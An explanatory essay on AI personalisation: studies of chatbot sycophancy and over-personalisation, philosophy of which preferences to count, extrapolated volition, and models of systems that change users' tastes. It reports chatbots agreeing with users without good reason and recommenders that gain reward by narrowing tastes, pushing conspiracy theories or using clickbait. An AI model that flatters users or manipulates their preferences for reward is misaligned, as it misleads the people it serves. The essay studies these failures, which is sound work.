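The user's manner mattered even more than her profile. With no profile, the average rate was 34% when she signalled that she wanted validation and 14% when she invited criticism, so someone who has already made up her mind is the least likely to be corrected.

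The 6.97 points probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, as the researchers acknowledge. Synthetic personas express their preferences more clearly and consistently than people do, and every message was relevant to the persona it was written for. The grading was also automated, and the main grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was one of the models tested. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates, because every condition used the same messages and grader. The test could also understate the effect, because each model gave only one reply, so any tendency for agreement to build up over a long conversation would be missed.

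### Too much personalisation

A chatbot can overuse what it knows about a user even when it isn't agreeing with her. It might mention her divorce when she asks about web browsers, or bring every question about food back to her marathon training. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this *over-personalisation* and divide it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. They tested six models, with and without memory systems, on 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

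Part of that drop is built into the test. A model with no memories can't bring them up, so its near-perfect score for avoiding irrelevant ones was guaranteed. The repetition score depends on how similar a model's replies to related questions are, so it might penalise a chatbot for consistently writing the way Ann likes. The results on factual errors are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting them fell from 81 to 39 out of 100 with the simplest memory system.

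The memory systems retrieved personal details even for unrelated questions, and the models gave each word of memory more than twice the weight of each word of the question. Making the model check its memories for relevance first, or condensing them, improved scores by up to 20%. But the most helpful methods often made the model worse at using memories when it should, by up to 8.5% on a separate test.

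In August 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, reported even larger effects. They tested 13 models on 3,000 cases, with and without a user profile and retrieved memories. These are the average scores:

| Measure | No user information | Profile and memories | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
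| Including useful options in advice | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

For the second measure, the researchers collected all the suggestions that models gave 50 personas for the same question. They then judged which suggestions would be useful to each persona and counted how many of those a reply contained. Models left out different useful suggestions depending on the persona's gender, age and health, which points to stereotyping. But people often want a short, tailored list from personalisation, so a lower score isn't always worse.

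The fall of 61.7 points is nearly nine times the increase Meta found because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues scored how far a reply moved from a general answer towards the user's preferences, while the Meta study counted only unwarranted agreement. A more informative experiment reversed the preference in the user's profile, and 94.8% of replies switched to the opposite side. That would be a success if Ann had asked for a poem, but these questions were supposed to be answerable without knowing who had asked, so the model was taking its answers from the profile.

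Wang and colleagues also asked models to consider, before replying, whether they needed the personal information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no information about the user. It seems fairly easy to stop a chatbot from mentioning an irrelevant detail, such as that the user is a nurse, but much harder to stop the user's opinions from influencing its own.

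### Agreeing with everyone in turn

Suppose half of a city's residents want more car-free streets and half don't, and a chatbot agrees with whoever is asking. Across all its conversations, it supports each side half the time, which matches the population, but no user hears the other side. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism can fail in this way even when a model's replies, taken together, represent everyone. They think a chatbot discussing a contested question should say that its view is one among several, point out where the user's view conflicts with others, and change its position only for a reason.

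In their illustration, a user plans to put her whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The chatbot warns her that she may need the money when the price is low. She replies, without offering a new argument, that the chatbot is being too cautious, and it tells her to go ahead.

One study used 198 two-message conversations in which the user states a view and then insists on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted towards the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a sample of 100. Independent coders judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's had a good reason. Both models held firm most often when the claim was checkable and gave way most often on personal and professional matters.

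The study is small, and the researchers wrote the conversations. In a third of them, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards her view wasn't always a mistake. The researchers call their figures for well-founded changes upper bounds, but they told coders to count unclear cases as giving in, which would make the true figures higher.

Coders also have to decide what counts as a good reason for a chatbot to change its answer. If it changes its advice after hearing about the user's own experience, a coder who accepts only published research would say it gave in, while one who also accepts personal experience would say it learned something. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting scores under several standards. Pure matters of taste don't raise this difficulty. If Ann says a second time that she wants the reply shorter, that is a good enough reason for the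 chatbot to shorten it.

### Preferences about other people

So far, the user's preferences have concerned only what she hears. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* ones, about what other people do or get. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he held that treating people as equals means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because counting the external ones would count some people's preferences twice.

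Suppose a library can afford either crime novels or poetry. Forty people want the novels for themselves and 50 want the poetry. Another 20 would borrow neither, but think crime readers are more deserving. The poetry wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count. Counting everyone's preference makes the novels win by 60 to 50, but only because 20 people who wouldn't borrow them approve of the people who would.

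A reward model can also mix what annotators want for themselves with what they want for other people, because annotators usually judge replies meant for somebody else. If an annotator thinks a chatbot should refuse to write a speech for someone else's same-sex wedding, a pooled reward gives her vote the same weight as that of someone who wants the speech. Developers could separate these preferences by asking annotators whether they would want a reply for themselves, and then whether other people should be able to get it.

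However, ignoring every external preference would exclude too much, including a mother's wish for her son to recover and a voter's support for disabled people's rights. Some preferences are also hard to classify. In the lock-picking example, group 2 cares about what the chatbot tells other people, but only because its members don't want to be burgled. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, deals separately with altruistic preferences, antisocial preferences, and personal preferences based on external ones.

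John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, instead excluded some preferences because of their motive. In a 1977 article, he ruled out those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill can't oblige anyone to help with cruelty. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes such preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even when doing so also harms oneself.

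If pleasure in another person's humiliation counts, a large enough audience could justify almost anything done to that person. If 1,000 users each gain 1 point from a chatbot's jokes about a classmate's appearance, and she loses 500, the jokes raise the total by 500 points. When the users' pleasure in her humiliation is excluded, the jokes lower the total by 500 points.

Neither exclusion covers an ordinary burglar. He wants the jewellery for himself, so his preference is personal, and he may feel no malice towards its owner. Helping him is objectionable because the owner loses her jewellery. If *i* is the burglar, the personal score r(x, i) doesn't count her loss, however accurately it represents what he wants. The developer therefore has to protect other people separately, either by including their interests in the decision or by setting limits that no user's score can override.

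### An objective floor

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI systems need fixed minimum standards, however much they adapt to people's values. They say a system should aim for competence, meaning that its advice works, while always staying accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help within those constraints, it should refuse.

A chatbot should adapt to its user in many ways, as long as it meets a minimum ethical standard. It should match her language and formality, and assume the laws of her country when she asks about a contract. It should also adapt its advice where reasonable people disagree, such as over how to weigh independence against family duty. But it shouldn't treat a bribe as acceptable because bribes are normal where she lives.

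Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people's reactions in the moment undermine what they say they want. People want an honest AI system and then reward the one that agrees with them. Many people also hold values that few developers would be willing to build in. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe that and still disapprove of it.

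Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint, and they accept that this rules out some lies that would help the user. For example, an inflated account of a treatment's benefits might persuade a patient to keep taking it, and a system optimised only for results would learn to exaggerate. Under their constraint, the system can choose what to emphasise, as a good doctor would, but it can't make things up. Similarly, it can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a customer's testimonial.

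Whoever defines the floor could be accused of imposing their own values on everyone else. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of the floor has a test outside anyone's preferences. Accuracy is tested against the world, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They concede that the choice of tests comes from a tradition, but say developers already accept that tradition in practice. They would publish the floor with its reasons and let people challenge it.

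This reply works best for accuracy. Whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on anyone's culture, and a chatbot that gave some users a different answer would be failing them. The reply is less convincing for the moral cases that motivate the proposal. Kazeev and Phan themselves report that hitting a child at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions and that 67 countries criminalise same-sex relationships. A government could enforce such a law predictably and against everyone. A chatbot can accurately report that physical punishment harms children, but concluding that the children's interests outweigh their parents' wishes requires a moral premise that isn't among the four standards. A floor that protects third parties has to include such a premise openly, which makes it fully subject to the objection.

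Leaving out the floor wouldn't avoid the objection, since a model's defaults also reflect somebody's values. A written floor at least gives people something specific to dispute. It should also be short, since personal tastes can easily slip into it. Kazeev and Phan would let a chatbot adapt to local date formats and dietary customs but not to imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". They are presumably joking, but preferring to cook in ounces isn't a mistake.

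### Sorting four requests

Suppose Ann's profile records that she likes short, plain replies, distrusts drug companies, drives to work and is angry with her landlord. She asks for four things.

When a user asks a chatbot for a poem for her sister's birthday, nearly everything about the poem depends on her taste. If she wants four rhyming lines, it doesn't matter that most annotators prefer free verse. But if she then asks whether a magazine would publish it, she is asking what editors would accept, and the chatbot shouldn't say yes to please her.

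If a user asks how vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should tell her that they don't, whatever her profile contains. It can keep the answer short, and if she distrusts drug companies, it can cite evidence from researchers they don't fund. Her opinions can't change the right medical answer, though personal facts such as an allergy can.

Suppose a user who drives asks a chatbot whether her city should have more car-free streets. The answer depends partly on evidence about traffic and trade, and partly on whose convenience matters more. The chatbot should correct factual errors on either side and present the main positions. It can explain how each proposal would affect her as a driver, but it should still include the case for car-free streets. If she asks for a letter opposing them, it can make the strongest argument it can without inventing statistics.

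In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user wants help ruining her landlord's ratings. He ignored black mould for six months and her daughter became ill, so the user plans to post bad reviews from several accounts. Her preference is external because it concerns what happens to him and to future tenants. Dworkin's rule would exclude all of it, while Harsanyi's would exclude her wish for revenge but keep her wish to warn other people. The wish to warn people is worth helping with, so the chatbot can take her anger seriously, help her write one honest review with photographs, and suggest reporting the landlord to the housing authority. It shouldn't help with the fake accounts, which would harm the landlord and deceive the tenants she wants to protect.

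## Tastes that change, and tastes the system changes

A personal score r(x, i) ties a preference to a person, but it doesn't settle which preference the system should follow when that person's preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She gave the first instruction expecting to make such a request, and the assistant can't follow both.

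Alice's present preference is the easiest to find out, and a system that follows it never has to tell her that she doesn't know what she wants. But following it would make her earlier instruction useless. Her later preferences have the benefit of hindsight, but the assistant can influence them. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to maximise her eventual satisfaction and finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might be horrified. Her *considered* preference, what she would want after more information and reflection, might match either of these or neither.

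### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) based a plan for very powerful AI on considered preferences. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

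The correction can go beyond simple facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this to everyone. A superintelligent system would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed together. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the system wouldn't simply follow the majority.

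Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now, ranging from a result she would agree with as soon as she heard the explanation to one she would find incomprehensible.

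As these quantities grow, Yudkowsky wants the system to become more cautious about promoting things, while still responding to warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

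He gives a stricter rule for people who want to help a friend, which is to stop extrapolating once the friend would no longer readily agree. People are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks powerful machines need different precautions, but the rule for friends seems a better fit for a chatbot choosing a reply, since its predictions are also unreliable and it can ask the user.

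### Armstrong's programme

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, has proposed a more piecemeal way to infer preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes an approach in which the AI system does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method for combining the results.

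Armstrong gets around his own proof by assuming that preferences exist in people's mental models, not in their behaviour. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich", she compares two situations that differ in only one respect. He calls this a *partial preference*. The system would collect many partial preferences and their strengths by working out how she would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create preferences instead of revealing existing ones. The system would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and add them up.

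People also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong uses these to adjust the weights. Suppose Ann's liking for celebrity gossip has a weight of 5 and her liking for science news a weight of 3. Simply adding up the weights puts gossip ahead by 2. But she also wishes she cared less about gossip. If this wish halves the weight on gossip, science leads by 0.5, and if it takes off only a fifth, gossip leads by 1. Ann's liking for each kind of news doesn't determine how large the adjustment should be. Armstrong would consult her preferences about how to combine preferences, and use his standard method where those don't settle the question.

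The result describes Ann at one moment. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to remain stable if people or machines become able to modify themselves, whereas people's actual jumble of preferences might drift. That stability could be a drawback for matters of taste. If Ann comes to like olives next year, a function that captured her tastes today would miss the change, unless it also gave weight to her wish to let her tastes develop.

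### Different routes of reflection

Both proposals need a procedure that leads from the actual person to a more considered version of her, and it is hard to say what makes one procedure the right one.

Giving Ann all the relevant information may not be neutral, because someone who knew everything would have a mind so unlike hers that she might not understand what it valued. If that mind told her that the best possible world consisted of intricate patterns of light, she would have to decide whether it had seen something wonderful or lost touch with everything she cares about. We could use Yudkowsky's measure of distance to detect this problem, but not to tell which of the two had happened.

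The order in which she learns things may matter too. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic, and an altruist discovers that it would do the same to her. She would call that change corruption before it happened, but afterwards she would say the book had helped her see the truth. If her idealised self reads the novel first, she may reject every later argument for generosity, and if she reads it last, she may find it shallow. She has reflected in both cases, so appealing to "what she would want after reflection" doesn't settle which version of her to follow.

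We could let Ann choose the procedure herself, but she may be undecided about that too, or choose badly. It also isn't obvious why her preferences about preferences should take priority over her other preferences. Her wish to care less about gossip is another desire, and it might come from snobbery.

Using the procedure that her idealised self would choose is circular, much like telling a divided committee to pick a voting system by using the best voting system. A procedure also isn't justified just because the person it produces approves of it, since someone who has been effectively brainwashed will probably approve of the brainwashing.

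Defenders of idealisation can reply that the routes may lead to many of the same conclusions. Hardly any thoughtful version of Ann would devote her life to eating bricks. Yudkowsky's plan leaves options open where the predictions diverge, and Armstrong hopes that different ways of combining preferences would all at least avoid disasters. The reply is fair if the aim is to rule out terrible outcomes, but it helps less when the choice is between two decent lives, or between gossip and science. In those cases Ann could treat her idealised selves as advisers. A chatbot might tell her how people like her tend to feel after a year without gossip, but she would still have to decide whose example to follow.

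### Whether there is anything to correct in a taste

People can ask for the wrong thing because they have the facts wrong, as Fred did about the box. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the fridge contains only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think he would ask for it if he could see inside. If there were juice but somebody had poisoned it, you wouldn't bring it. In both cases, you correct for his mistaken beliefs about the fridge without changing his taste for orange juice.

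A taste for something unfamiliar is less clear-cut. Suppose Ann dislikes her first four olives and enjoys the fifth. We could say that she discovered a liking she had all along, or that the olives gave her a new one. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between these descriptions. But if a recommender suggested the olives, it informed Ann about herself on the first description and changed her on the second. Either way, Ann wasn't making a mistake when she disliked olives. If two people can disagree about olives without fault, so can one person at two times, as MacFarlane suggested with the example of his boyhood love of fish sticks.

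Some people want different tastes from the ones they have. If Ann wishes she enjoyed jazz, her present wish is a good reason for a system to play her some. The system doesn't need to predict that an ideally informed Ann would love jazz.

Arbital accepts that reflection may never produce agreement on pizza toppings, and concludes that a system built on extrapolated volition should protect people from catastrophe and leave their toppings alone. The entry also considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores fits those choices, but there are still sensible ways to help her. She could choose from all three at once, or get whichever makes her happiest. The system could let her choose and only make sure the pizza is safe. It could also work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular, but if her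 answer depends on how someone explains this to her, Arbital falls back on the other methods. Giving her pepperoni because she would like the taste best would not help her if she is a vegetarian.

So a considered preference about a mere taste doesn't require much idealisation. The person usually needs only an accurate description of the options, a chance to try them and some time to choose.

### When the system can change the reward

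A recommender or chatbot can also cause people's tastes to change. Carroll and colleagues describe this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which extends the usual mathematical model of a machine that acts step by step.

In the usual model, taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′ earns a fixed reward, R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues write R_θ(s, a, s′) instead, where θ stands for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything that affects her judgment, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The model also has a rule for what happens next:

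T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This gives the chance that the situation becomes s′ and her cognitive state becomes θ′. Because the rule includes the system's action, a, the system's actions can change the standard by which she judges them.

If one plan is best by the standards of every cognitive state θ the person could reach, the system can follow it. Otherwise the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which states count. They would still have to decide this if θ were treated as one more feature of the situation.

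In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He starts out opposed, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. Once he believes, each further exposure is worth +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Most people would blame the system for this. But suppose the example involved difficult music, which Bob hates at first and then loves for the rest of his life. Many people would call that an education, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

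### Eight ways to judge a narrowed taste

The possible standards are easier to compare in a case with milder stakes. Hana has varied taste in music. Each day a recommender can play her a mix or a single genre, and ten days of the single genre would narrow her taste for good. A day's music is worth this much to her:

| | Mix | Single genre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With her varied taste | 5 | 2 |
| With a narrowed taste | 3 | 8 |

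Over 30 days, playing the mix earns 30 × 5 = 150. Playing the single genre earns 10 × 2 + 20 × 8 = 180, so a recommender that maximises this total will narrow her taste. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, which judge the two plans as follows:

| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Mix | Single genre | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Hana's on each day | 150 | 180 | Single genre |
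| Final | Hana's at the end, applied to every day | 150 | 240 | Single genre |
| Initial | Hana's at the start, applied to every day | 150 | 60 | Mix |
| Natural shifts | Hana's as it would have been without the system | 150 | 60 | Mix |
| Constrained real-time | Hana's on each day, but the system may not alter her taste | 150 | Ruled out | Mix |
| Myopic | Hana's today, ignoring the future | 5 | 2 | Mix |
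| Privileged | One taste that somebody selects | 150 or 90 | 60 or 240 | Depends on the taste selected |
| Unambiguous desirability | Both tastes, each compared with having no recommender | Passes | Fails | Mix, among others |

(The natural-shifts row assumes that Hana's taste would have stayed varied, and the constrained row that playing the mix doesn't affect it.)

The first two standards matter most in practice because, according to Carroll and colleagues, existing systems come close to using them. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually add up clicks or other engagement, which reflects what the user likes at the time. In RLHF, annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this resembles the final standard and could help explain sycophancy such as flattery. The comparison is loose, since they also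 list RLHF as an example of the myopic standard.

The initial standard protects Hana, but it would also hold her to a taste she had outgrown. If she had arrived with the narrowed taste, the recommender would play the single genre every day, even if she later began to miss variety. The same standard could do real harm in a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Charlie, who begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimised for his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

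A system can also change someone by serving their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. Judged by his initial preferences, an assistant should urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though each further period would be worth −10 by his new preferences.

The natural shifts standard would let Hana's taste develop. If her taste would have narrowed by itself after 15 days, the recommender would switch to the single genre on day 16. But this standard judges the system against whatever would have happened without it, so nothing the system does can count as an improvement on that outcome. The constrained standard forbids influence altogether, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only doing nothing satisfies it.

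They class extrapolated volition as a privileged standard, because it judges everything by one selected set of preferences. The recommender plays the mix if Hana's idealised self has varied taste, and the single genre if that self has narrow taste. The difficulty is deciding which idealised self is the right one, since different ways of reflecting may lead to different selves.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last standard themselves. A plan passes only if it is at least as good as having no system when judged by each taste Hana could have. The system then picks a passing plan that no other passing plan beats by every taste. Suppose the music Hana would find without the recommender is worth 4 a day by her varied taste and 2 by a narrowed one, or 120 and 60 over the month. The mix passes because it is worth 150 and 90, but the single genre fails because it is worth only 60 by her varied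 taste. In Bob's case, no plan that shows him conspiracy theories passes.

This test is appealing, but it gives less protection than it seems to. A plan of 10 days of the single genre followed by 20 days of the mix scores 120 by her varied taste and 140 by a narrowed one, so it passes, and no other plan scores higher by both. But Hana would get 10 days worth 2 each and then, with her taste narrowed, 20 days worth 3 each. Her total would be 80, compared with 120 if she had never used the recommender.

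### From incentives to evidence

These examples show what a system gains from influencing people, but not how often real systems do it. Carroll and colleagues describe their cases as simple proofs that each standard can fail, and leave work with real human data for later. They cite clickbait and sycophancy as documented kinds of influence that fit their account. In both, systems exploit people's reactions, but a reader can fall for a misleading headline every day without any change in what she likes to read.

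Usage records can't show whether a system changed someone's tastes either. Suppose that after a month, 80% of what Hana plays belongs to one genre. The recommender may have learned that she already loved the genre, led her to love it, or stopped offering her much else. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and then let them choose freely from a wide selection, preferably some weeks later. Finding out whether chatbots change people's opinions would take the same kind of experiment. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed her own. This might gradually narrow what she considers reasonable, but they measured only the replies, not the effect on users.

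An experiment can measure how much a system changes people's opinions and how long the change lasts, but someone still has to judge whether the influence was legitimate. A chatbot that makes people less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, for example, has changed their opinions by giving them accurate information.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to shorten the system's planning horizon. In Hana's case, narrowing her taste is worthwhile for the recommender only if it plans more than 20 days ahead. A shorter horizon also removes any influence that takes longer than the horizon.

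If a system plans far enough ahead, the later gains from narrowing can outweigh almost any initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove this for people who have two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, a system that adds up real-time rewards will favour the change once its planning horizon is long enough. Even if each of the ten days of narrowing were worth −100 to Hana, a recommender that planned for more than 360 days would still do it.

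A short horizon encourages other kinds of influence, those that raise reward immediately but lower it later. Suppose a news app earns 5 from an honest headline and 7 from clickbait, but a reader who saw clickbait yesterday trusts the app less, so an honest headline today earns only 1 and clickbait only 3. An app that maximizes each day's earnings separately always chooses clickbait, and earns 7 + 29 × 3 = 94 over 30 days. Honest headlines would earn 150. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Changing the horizon therefore replaces some bad incentives with others, and a short one also limits what a tutor or therapy chatbot can achieve.

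A developer could instead subtract a penalty for any change the system causes. A penalty of 50 would protect Hana over 30 days, when narrowing her taste gains only 30. Over 60 days narrowing gains 120, so the penalty would have to grow with the time horizon. The developer also needs to know how her taste would have developed without the recommender, which is hard to estimate when she uses it every day. A penalty that ignores whether a change is good would count equally against narrowing her taste and teaching her to enjoy jazz. And a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to keep the penalty small.

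Consent distinguishes these two cases better. If Hana asks for ten days of jazz because she hopes to grow into it, the recommender can help her change. She has to agree beforehand, because if her taste had been narrowed, she would still rate the month at 240 afterwards. She also needs to know what she is agreeing to, which a general clause about "personalised content" wouldn't tell her. In the model, a reward function can't directly express a wish to change or to stay the same, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that it can. Consent doesn't settle Alice's case, because she agreed to a restriction and now wants to withdraw. A cooling-off period might be a reasonable compromise, where the assistant lifts the ban on fast food if she still wants that the next day.

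Letting users inspect and edit their profiles would help with errors. If Hana's nephew borrows her phone and her profile then wrongly records that she likes only one genre, she can delete the entry. Editing wouldn't help much if her taste had really narrowed, because she would agree with the entry. Retraining on fresh feedback has the same weakness, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories. A profile that kept dated earlier versions would be more useful, since Hana could see that she used to play six genres and decide whether she misses them.
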